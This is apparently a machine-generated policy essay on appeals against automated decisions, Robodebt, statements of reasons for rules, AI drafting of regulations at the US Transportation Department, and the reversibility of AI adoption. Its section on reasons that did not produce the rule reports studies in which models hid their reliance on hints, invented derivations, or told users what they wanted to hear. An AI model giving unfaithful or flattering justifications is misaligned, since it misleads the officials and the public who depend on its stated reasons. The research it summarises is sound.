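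Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), he must first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, and the bill creates no new right for individuals to sue. They can still sue under existing laws, such as those against discrimination.

A federal court has limited even that enforcement. The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued at the parties' request, also covers the replacement law. It bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or other enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The state adopted its final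 regulations in November 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), and xAI had 28 days from then to make that request.

The order does not suspend the law, so organisations still have to comply from 1 January. But the order's protection depends on the date of the violation. If a company refuses someone a review in January and the court rules in June, the attorney general cannot pursue that refusal afterwards, even if Colorado wins.

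| Rule | Explanation | Human review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Yes | Yes, for most permitted automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | Uncertain before December 2027 |
| California | Yes, on request | A business can offer an appeal instead of some opt-outs | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, if commercially reasonable | January 2027, with limits on enforcement |

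### What happens to real refusals

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and some use AI to help review the requests. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals fully or partly reversed about 9% of all refusals.

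That can't be compared directly with the benefits office's 4%, because the 10,000 refusals in the example were all wrong and some of Medicare Advantage's were surely right. Nobody knows how many of the refusals that patients didn't appeal were mistakes. If they were wrong as often as the ones people appealed, the appeals corrected only 11.5% of the mistakes. If 30% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the appeals corrected about a quarter. Both estimates assume that every successful appeal exposed a mistake, but KFF points out that some of the original requests may just have been missing a document.

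The newest figures are less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025. This figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers also only have to publish percentages, so a reported success rate of 0% could mean that an insurer rejected a thousand appeals or received none. Without the number of appeals, nobody can work out what share of all 2025 refusals insurers reversed.

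Outside review may help people win appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. That doesn't happen in the privately run part of Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, or in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. In 2025, 47% of appeals succeeded in the former and 43% in the latter. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review appeals more carefully when an outsider may check their work. The programmes differ in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

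In the government-run version of Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so only 1.8% of refusals were reversed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Most platforms must also run a free complaint system in which qualified staff supervise the decisions. According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through these systems by early 2026, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Platforms record billions of moderation decisions a year, so users evidently challenge only a small share, although many of the decisions concern spam that nobody would defend.

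Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings are not binding, so a platform can refuse to restore an account even after the user wins.

### People who do not appeal

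Some people never find out that they have something to appeal. Lawsuits over MiDAS alleged that the Michigan agency sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. By the time they learned of the accusation, the deadline could have passed.

Others know about the refusal but reasonably decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a claimant would gain 2,000 by winning, and the forms, phone calls and worry would cost her the equivalent of 300. If she thinks she has a 10% chance, the appeal is worth only 200 to her, so she doesn't appeal. If she knew the real chance was 80%, she would value it at 1,600 and go ahead. Publishing the success rate could increase the number of appeals at almost no cost, as long as the figure covered cases like hers.

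Money that arrives months later is little use to someone who can't pay this week's rent. She may take any job she can find, or borrow from relatives, and have no time left for a dispute. The people a wrong refusal harms most may therefore be among the least likely to contest it.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that people affected by a decision often lack the legal, technical and organisational resources needed to contest it. A doctor can appeal on behalf of a Medicare Advantage patient, but a benefit claimant usually has no professional who already knows her case and has a reason to pursue it.

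The appeal procedure also matters. Medicare Advantage insurers all work under the same federal rules, yet the share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. The gap doesn't prove that Kaiser makes appeals difficult, because Kaiser runs its own hospitals and is unusual in other ways. But it does show that use of the same legal right to appeal can vary widely between insurers.

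The benefits office could let people appeal by ticking a box on the refusal letter, and a caseworker could then phone them for the details. This would bring in weak appeals along with strong ones. If a reviewer can decide ten appeals a week, the 1,300 in the example would take 130 weeks and cost about 125,000 at a salary of 50,000 a year. Doubling the number of appeals would double that cost, but it would also correct another 400 wrongful refusals, worth 0.8 million to the people affected.

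### From single cases to the system

Even if every wrongly refused claimant appealed and won, the model would go on refusing the same sort of people, because reversing a refusal doesn't fix the flaw that caused it. For appeals to raise the rate of use, someone has to collect the cases, find what they have in common and have a duty to act on it.

Suppose that 240 of the benefits office's 400 successful appeals came from seasonal workers, who make up a tenth of its claimants. If ten reviewers shared the work over several years, each would have seen about 24 such cases and might not have noticed a pattern. An analyst with the full list would spot it in an afternoon. If seasonal workers also accounted for 6,000 of the 10,000 wrongful refusals, the office could correct the model and reopen all 6,000 cases. That is 25 times as many as those workers' appeals corrected.

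A pattern can show up even when very few people appeal. If only 1% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, with the same success rate and mix of people, the list would still contain 80 successful appeals, 48 of them from seasonal workers. A low appeal rate therefore hurts the people owed money more than it hinders an office looking for a flaw.

But appeals can only reveal mistakes that affect people who appeal. If claimants who read little English never appeal, an office could treat them badly for years without any of their cases appearing on the list. The random checks of refused claims in the proposed review clause would include people who don't appeal, because caseworkers would choose the claims whether or not anyone had complained.

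*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed, along with a duty to respond to substantial points. It also suggests regular reviews of recurring problems and a way for people to petition for rule changes. At the benefits office, 20 successful appeals on the same ground within three months could start a 30-day deadline for the head of the office to change the practice or publish a reason for keeping it. Staff could not refuse anyone on that ground in the meantime.

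This kind of trigger gives staff a reason to describe similar mistakes in different words, so that no category reaches 20. Someone outside the office should therefore classify the appeals. The office should also count appeals it settles before a hearing, since those may be its weakest cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated calculation rather than AI, shows how long a government can lose individual cases without changing the rule behind them. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

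Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year would make it look as though she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. The agency would tell her she owed money, and she would have to find old payslips to prove she didn't.

Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and he repeated this in other cases that year. But his rulings decided only the cases in front of him, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public, but it didn't, and it kept using averaging on everyone else.

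The scheme began to fail in 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two cases to the Federal Court. The first was for Madeleine Masterton. After she sued, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left her little to dispute. The second was for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. It also recalculated her debt, as almost nothing, but her lawyers pressed the court to rule on whether the original debt had been lawful.

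Faced with this litigation, the government sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer. He advised in September 2019 that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and later that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, it conceded Amato's case. Press coverage, parliamentary inquiries and a public campaign had also put pressure on ministers, so the court cases may not fully explain the reversal, but they made it much harder for the government to avoid the legal question.

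In 2021 a judge approving the settlement of a later class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A class action lets many people sue together instead of appealing separately. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* recommends it for harms that affect whole groups, because people can pool their money and evidence, and the defendant can't end the case by paying one of them.

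The royal commission that reported on Robodebt in 2023 recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 has a panel for cases that raise issues of wider importance. These changes should make it harder to overlook a ruling like Carney's, although a government could still settle a case before anyone decides it.

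### Whether appeals can protect a flawed system

During Robodebt, the government could truthfully say that anyone who disagreed with a debt had a right to a review. Critics of contestability worry that such a right makes a bad system look acceptable. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* takes this worry furthest in its account of legitimacy laundering. In its speculative scenario, a public register of objections reassures people, who don't notice that the auditors are AI systems.

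The paper supports this by simulating human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what its AI systems recommend. Without countermeasures, simulated capacity falls below the point of no return in about 18 years. Appeal registers and similar measures delay this to about 25 years but don't prevent it.

The result depends heavily on how the model works. If C is capacity and D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, then

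next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if nobody uses the capacity).

If the institution delegates everything, capacity falls by 17% a year when people never use it, halving in about four years, and by 8% a year when they do, halving in about eight. This equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, so contestation can only slow the decline. In a real office, however, people can learn. A reviewer who decides appeals from the original evidence gets the same practice as a caseworker who works without the score.

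The milder form of the objection has better support. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. Medicare Advantage may be an example. Each year from 2019 to 2024, its insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed, yet they still refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, slightly more than in 2022. If insurers were learning from the appeals they lost, we might expect them to approve more of those requests the first time. Missing paperwork could account for some of the pattern, but insurers had six years to fix that problem.

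The paper proposes keeping appeals but taking control of them away from the organisation that made the decision. The provider of the system should not choose which cases a reviewer may hear, and reviewers should have a guaranteed right to see the records. A successful appeal should also have a visible route to a change in policy. Abolishing appeals because they can mislead the public would be a mistake, since Amato's right to go to court forced the Australian government to defend averaging or give it up.

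A register of appeals and rule changes would also let outsiders check whether the objection applies to a particular office. If the benefits office's register showed 400 successful appeals and no change to the model, the threshold or the instructions to staff, the ministry would have good reason to suspend refusals based on the score until the office explained why nothing had changed.

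## Written reasons for rules drafted by AI

When a run of successful appeals suggests that a rule is hurting people it shouldn't, someone at the benefits office has to decide whether to change it. To decide well, she needs to know what the rule was for. AI can now draft a rule and its reasons in minutes, so the office will probably have plenty of text to consult, but that text may not help her.

### What a later reformer needs to know

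Suppose the office adopted a payslip rule five years ago. A claimant who has had more than three employers in the past 12 months must send in a payslip from each before the office pays. The rule delays payments to many seasonal workers, and a new head of the office wants to drop it, but everyone who worked on it has left. They may have wanted to catch people who were claiming while they still had a job. Or they may have needed the payslips only as input to an early version of the scoring model, in which case the office could drop the rule without losing anything.

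Without a record of why a rule was written, a reviewer can mistakenly keep one that no longer serves a purpose, as the University of Oxford did with its oath against Henry Symeonis, or remove one that still does.

Suppose dropping the rule would gain 1 million if it is obsolete and lose 3 million if it is still useful, and she thinks there is a 60% chance it is obsolete. If she dropped it without knowing which, she would lose 0.6 million on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6), so she keeps it. If a written statement let her find out, she would drop the rule only when it was obsolete and gain 0.6 million on average. This is the option value in Fisher's model, except that the planner there has to wait for new information, while here somebody in the office once had the information and didn't write it down.

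When a rule has no written reasons, people who want to keep it have an advantage, because they can suggest a new purpose each time someone shows that the last one no longer applies.

### A specimen statement

A usable statement of reasons covers the rule's purpose, the evidence for the rule, the alternatives the office rejected, the effects the office expects and the conditions under which it should drop the rule. The statement explains the rule as a whole, whereas a claimant who is refused might get an explanation of only her own case. A statement for the payslip rule might read like this.

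| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop payments for weeks in which the claimant was working. Employers can report wages up to six weeks late, so we often can't see a claimant's latest job. |
| Evidence | Caseworkers checked 500 paid claims, chosen at random. They found overpayments in 12 of the 80 claims from people with more than three employers (15%) and in 21 of the other 420 (5%). Late wage reports caused 9 of the 12. |
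| Rejected alternatives | Asking everyone for payslips would delay 10,000 claims a week. Paying first and recovering the money later would leave people with debts. Phoning only the latest employer might work as well, but we haven't tried it. |
| Expected effects | Within a year, overpayments in this group should fall from 15% to about 7%. Payment will take about nine days longer, and about 3% of people entitled to money will give up. |
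| When to drop it | When employers report wages within a week, if overpayments in this group are still above 12% after a year, or if more than 5% of entitled people give up. |

With these written reasons, the new head can start by asking how quickly employers now report wages. She can see that the evidence was thin, since with only 80 claims the true rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 24%. She can also try phoning the latest employer instead. The conditions for dropping the rule need some care. If the office had promised to drop it once overpayments were low, a low figure could have meant either that the rule was no longer needed or that it was working.

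A more fluent text might instead read: "This rule strengthens the integrity of the benefits system while ensuring timely support for those in need. It reflects a careful assessment of the evidence and the alternatives." Both sentences could be true, but they would fit a rule abolishing the payslip requirement equally well, so they can't help anyone choose between the two rules.

The specimen takes more work to write, mainly because of the random check. But the office would need such checks for its review clause anyway, and it doesn't need a full statement for a rule about opening hours.

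### What American law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of a final rule's basis and purpose. Agencies put this in the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, notes that under federal publishing rules a non-expert should be able to follow the preamble. Many preambles are far from concise because agencies write them to withstand judicial review, in which a judge can strike down a poorly reasoned rule as "arbitrary and capricious".

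The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency cancelling a safety standard must meet the same test as one creating it. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a rule that would have made carmakers fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. It had concluded that most makers would choose detachable belts and that many people would leave them detached. Pierce (2026) explains that the agency failed the test because it had not considered an alternative to cancelling the rule and had relied on a finding that the evidence contradicted. The alternative was to require airbags alone.

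In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, four justices thought the agency's view of detachable belts was reasonable, but they agreed with the rest of the Court about airbags. Rehnquist wrote for the four that the agency "gave no explanation at all" on airbags, and that it could still cancel the whole standard if it found a rational explanation.

In 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new version of the standard and said it would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seatbelt laws by April 1989. Not enough states did, so the requirement stayed.

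*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) dealt with policy changes more generally. The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided to treat them as violations. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and has good reasons for the new one, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old one. The Court restated the basic test in 2025.

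This duty protects good rules from careless repeal, but it also protects bad ones, because a reformer has to justify repealing a rule as carefully as her predecessor justified adopting it. In 2020 the Court blocked the Trump administration's first attempt to end a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country illegally as children, partly because the government had not considered how much they had come to rely on it. Vester, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls the question of how strictly courts should review changes of policy one of the most contested in administrative law. If reliance grows with time, a flawed rule becomes harder to remove legally as well as practically.

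A statement like the specimen makes a rule easier to change in some ways and harder in others. Its conditions for dropping the rule give people reason not to rely on it forever, and a reformer can cite any condition that has been met as her reason for change. But she may also have to contradict the finding of 15%, while a vague statement contains no findings to contradict. An agency that wants to stay free to change its mind therefore has some incentive to write vaguely, though that freedom is of little use to a successor who has no idea what the rule did.

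The Administrative Conference's Recommendation 2026-6, adopted in June 2026, covers most of the specimen's parts. It advises agencies to explain why a rule is preferable to the status quo and how they considered significant alternatives. It also advises them not to overstate their certainty when they rely on predictions from incomplete evidence. Earlier recommendations encourage agencies to discuss plans for later review in their preambles. None of these recommendations is binding, and a plan for later review is weaker than a stated condition for dropping the rule.

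The legal duty to publish reasons also has gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about public benefits, although other laws sometimes reimpose the duty, and it generally exempts internal instructions to staff. A federal office could therefore adopt something like the payslip rule without publishing any reasons.

### The EU's duty to state reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This duty covers laws passed by the European Parliament and the Council, whereas the American duty under the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress. The reasons usually appear as numbered recitals at the start of the act, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that lacks adequate reasons.

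But the Court asks for less detail in general rules than in decisions about particular people or firms. The recitals of a general rule can just describe the situation that led to it and its broad objectives, so the first row of the specimen would probably be enough. In Europe too, an act that repeals a rule needs reasons, though a short recital may again be enough. Article 296 binds the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits office applying national law would have to follow its own country's rules on giving reasons.

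### Reasons that did not produce the rule

A language model could fill in every row of the specimen in under a minute, but the entries might sound right and still be unrelated to why the office wanted the rule.

Researchers have studied a version of this problem in the written working, or chain of thought, that many models produce before an answer. They call the working faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, find cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the working mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), in experiments published in 2025, models trained to reason in steps acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that models given the correct answer as a hint often invented a derivation to support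 it.

A second test removes the model's written reasoning or replaces it with a misleading version. If the model still gives the same answer, the reasoning probably didn't determine it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer", meaning one the model had reached before it wrote any reasoning.

Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, and notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may need to write out its reasoning to calculate how much the payslip rule would save, but it can praise the rule without doing so.

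These tests mostly used questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old, so the 20% figure can't be applied to preambles. But the hint experiments resemble one common way of drafting, in which an official decides to repeal a rule and then asks a model to write the justification. She has already given the model the answer, and even a perfectly faithful model couldn't report her reasons for the repeal unless she had put them in the prompt.

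The problem is different when the model proposes the rule. Suppose the office's model suggested the payslip rule after reading old cases. Investigators in those cases had checked people with many employers more often than others, and had therefore found more of their overpayments. When staff asked for a reason, the model gave a plausible one, that employers reported wages late. If employers never started reporting faster, the office might keep the rule for a decade, even though it reflected only whom the investigators had chosen to check.

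The random check in the specimen guards against this, because caseworkers choose the claims without regard to the number of employers. If the check had found overpayments in 5% of both groups, the rule would have had no basis, whatever the model wrote. An office can therefore make good use of a reason from an unreliable source if it contains a claim that staff can test and someone tests it.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, accept that agency staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its answer. But they think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the published reasons are sound, unless something else makes the judge suspicious. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, sees more legal risk. At a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing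 role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), she argued that a "black box" could make it hard for a court to tell whether an agency had engaged in reasonable decision-making. The two views are compatible if judges examine the use of AI only when the published reasons seem weak.

### The US Department of Transportation and Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. By law, every rule would still need a statement of its basis and purpose, and reasons good enough to survive in court.

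At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation and employees could do the rest, including catching the model's mistakes. One employee took this to mean their job would be to "proofread". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts to be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea, and said Gemini shouldn't need more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. ProPublica did not report any requirement for an official to write down, before Gemini started drafting, why the department wanted the rule.

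According to one attendee, the presenter also said that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad". Preambles can indeed be long and defensive, but they are also where a later reformer would look for a rule's purpose. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

Much of this account comes from meeting notes and the memories of unnamed employees, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. At the time, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it, so outsiders could not examine any reasons for it.

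### Whether officials check the draft

There seems to be no published study of how often officials check AI-drafted rules, or how well. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) quotes the administrative law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He also warns that confident, polished text can lead people to defer to it, and that models tend to produce what their users want to hear, so a leading prompt will produce a one-sided case.

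Time also limits how many drafts people can check. Suppose a lawyer works 1,600 hours a year and needs 40 hours to check a draft rule properly. She can check 40 drafts a year. In the same number of hours, someone using a model that needs 20 minutes per draft could produce 4,800. Ascher proposes that agencies limit their use of these models according to how much time people have for checking. But the Transportation Department had fewer people to check drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

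Ascher also advises agencies not to use a model where checking its output would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a rule's consistency with one court decision, but checking it against all the relevant ones would mean repeating the research. By the same test, the specimen is better than the fluent version. A caseworker could check "12 of the 80" against the files in a day, but to check "a careful assessment of the evidence" she would first have to look for the assessment.

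### Official guidance and proposals

The Administrative Conference warned in its *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI could displace human decision-making and discretion. Its new recommendation on preambles does not address AI drafting, but it lists an earlier recommendation that encourages agencies to discuss in the preamble any contractors who performed rulemaking work. Extending that practice to AI models would be a small step.

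Jones and Ünel would go further and have agencies disclose which model they used, at what stages and with what inputs, and how staff reviewed the results, and invite public comment on those choices. They also suggest asking the model for several options. An agency that chooses among three proposed standards, each listed with its advantages and disadvantages, may be on firmer legal ground than one that adopts a single suggestion without further explanation. It would also have the start of a list of rejected alternatives. But the list is only useful if officials seriously considered the other two, and a model could easily supply two weak options that make the third look good.

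A reformer may also want the prompt, which could reveal that an official had asked for arguments on only one side. Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output have the prompt in front of them, but the prompt may not survive. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August 2026 according to Government Executive (2026), treats prompts as likely federal records if an agency saves them in its own system and staff circulate them or use them for official purposes. Rough notes and early drafts that nobody circulates usually don't count.

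Even a prompt that counts as a record can be an "intermediary" record if staff used it only to create a later document, and the agency may destroy it once that document exists. The guidance also states that agencies' records policies must help officials' successors and document how the agency made its decisions, so an agency would have good grounds for keeping the prompt used to draft a preamble. But each agency decides what qualifies. Since keeping a few pages of text costs almost nothing, the benefits office should store the prompt with the rule.

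### People rationalise too

One objection is that officials also invent reasons after they have decided. Jones and Ünel describe agencies that nearly finish a rule before inviting comments, then use the final version to protect it against lawsuits. Individuals do this without noticing. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but did not mention its position when asked why.

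So the difference between human and machine reasons is smaller than it appears, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that no agency meets. The usual reply is that officials can be questioned. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Emails and sworn testimony showed that he had wanted the question long before and that his own staff had prompted the Justice Department to ask for it, which the written reasons alone would not have revealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back.

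That case was exceptional, because American courts rarely allow anyone to question officials about their private reasoning. Researchers can do so more easily outside court. For the study behind the new recommendation on preambles, Daniel Deacon interviewed nineteen current and former officials who had written such explanations, according to Notice & Comment's *Loper Bright's Impact*. Moffa and Philips (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that agencies can also use memoranda, emails and even sworn statements to show a court what their reasons were at the time. All of these sources depend on a person having had reasons, so an official who merely proofread a model's draft can testify only that she found no mistakes.

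Rules also get harder to question over time. The new head of the benefits office can't ask about the payslip rule because everyone who knew about it has left.

A model is easier to examine than an official in one respect, because staff can run a model again with something changed but can't rerun an official's decision. Suppose the office asks the model 50 times for a rule on overpayments, giving it the results of the random check, and 50 times without them. If it proposes the payslip rule 45 times with the results and 44 times without, the evidence in the statement made almost no difference to the proposal. However, the test shows only what influenced the model, and the officials who accepted its proposal may have had other reasons. The office needs to run the test when it adopts the rule and keep the results, since the supplier may retire that version of the model within a year or so.

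The official responsible could reduce the problem by writing the five parts of the statement herself, in rough notes, before she asks the model for anything. The model could then turn the notes into readable prose and look for objections she had missed. A colleague who hadn't worked on the rule could question the official for half an hour, without the draft in front of her, and add the official's answers to the file. The published statement would name her and identify the parts the model supplied. This might take a day on top of the random check, so the office should reserve it for rules that can delay or refuse someone's money.

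## The case for reversibility and the objections to it

A day spent writing down the reasons for a rule pays off only if someone later needs to change the rule and does so wisely. The same is true of practice days, swap tests and exit plans. The general case for paying for them rests on four premises:

- People often can't know about a flaw in an embedded objective when they adopt the system.
- They will notice the flaw before reversal becomes unaffordable.
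- Someone with authority will then act.
- People won't mainly use the same provisions to remove sound arrangements.

If buyers could spot every flaw in advance, checking systems before buying them would be cheaper than keeping them reversible. A safeguard wastes money if people notice flaws too late or nobody acts on them, and it does harm if people mostly use it against sound arrangements.

### Flaws that nobody can see at the start

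The invented benefits office could not easily have seen the flaw in its model, because it had no record of the people it had wrongly turned away. Other flaws appear only after adoption. Staff may come to trust a score more than they should, or a reasonable goal may go out of date. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls the second problem "moral incompleteness", meaning that people can't list in advance everything they will later care about. For example, a model that flags anyone with four employers in a year might be tolerable while few people work that way, but become indefensible once many do.

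Lawmakers find technology hard to predict too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. It also cites a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best systems available. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

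However, some flaws can be found before a system is adopted. The royal commission on Robodebt found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's income might not be lawful. Better checks at that stage reduce the value of a safeguard. If they cut the chance of a flaw in the benefits office's model from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected benefit of a safeguard that always works falls from 4.5 million to 1.5 million.

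### Noticing in time

Colorado's new law on agency rules requires a review every five years, Australian regulations expire after about 10 years, and Texas agencies typically come up for renewal every 12 years. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all in 2026, and Verint has had to replace its language models about once a year.

Suppose the benefits office also changes its model every year. As before, leaving the whole arrangement costs 5 million in the third year and 3 million more each year after that, and would avoid a loss of 20 million.

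| Review after | Models used by then | Cost of reversal (millions) | Gain from reversal (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 years | 10 | 26 | −6 |
| 12 years | 12 | 32 | −12 |

Only the five-year review comes early enough for reversal to be worthwhile, and by then the reviewer has at most a year of data on the current model. Data on earlier models can help fill this gap, because the objective can stay the same when a model is replaced. If the office trains all five models on the same old cases, evidence about the first probably applies to the fifth. The reviewer should therefore examine what the score rewards as well as how the latest model performs.

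### The reversibility threshold

The table is based on the assumption that reversal gets steadily more expensive. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding lost expertise would cost so much, for so long, that a sensible institution wouldn't try. In its simulation, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years under the central assumptions, 8 to 12 if they lose capacity quickly, and 40 to 50 if slowly. That range is too wide to give an office much help in choosing a review date.

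The paper also looks for the pattern in American budgets, and reports that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. This measures money rather than skill and is unrelated to AI. The figures also contain a mistake, because the paper describes the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending, which was about $2.7 trillion that year.

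A more detailed account of how a threshold might arise comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They write people's capability as H, from 0 to 1, and the share of work they hand to AI as D. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, is the ability to relearn from almost nothing. People learn only from work they still do, and they learn faster if some skill remains to build on. Suppose an institution takes all its work back, so that D is 0. If it still has half its capability, it recovers at a rate of about 0.255α. If it has none left, the rate is 0.01α, about 25 times slower.

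In the full simulation, people also delegate more as AI improves relative to them. Their capability settles at 0.59 when AI is 85% as good as an expert, and at 0.16 when it is 90% as good. If people have to do 20% of their tasks without AI, they keep 92% more capability than in the baseline. For the benefits office's caseworkers, 20% would be one day a week without AI.

The evidence for the model is weak. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from one result in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, and they acknowledge that such a fit can't test the model. Their main test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. It treats delegation as given, so it leaves out the feedback that causes the sudden collapse in the model.

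The very slow recovery also depends on setting ε to 0.01. An office could recover much faster by recruiting experienced caseworkers from a neighbouring region or rehiring former ones. A threshold would be more dangerous if every region gave up the skill at about the same time and nobody was left to hire.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) also concludes that reducing the use of AI may not restore lost capacity. But it makes the same assumption that people keep up their capacity only by using it, so it adds little independent support. The threshold remains a hypothesis, and there seems to be no documented case of an institution crossing one because of AI. Practice days are worth having even if there is no threshold.

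### Why people may not act

Michigan's agency head knew that MiDAS was flawed, but his agency kept using it. Cost is one reason this happens. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that only minimises costs. Once an AI system becomes cheaper than a person, after accounting for risk, the organisation never goes back to the person unless conditions change. The model assumes that switching is free, so the organisation could easily go back but has no reason to.

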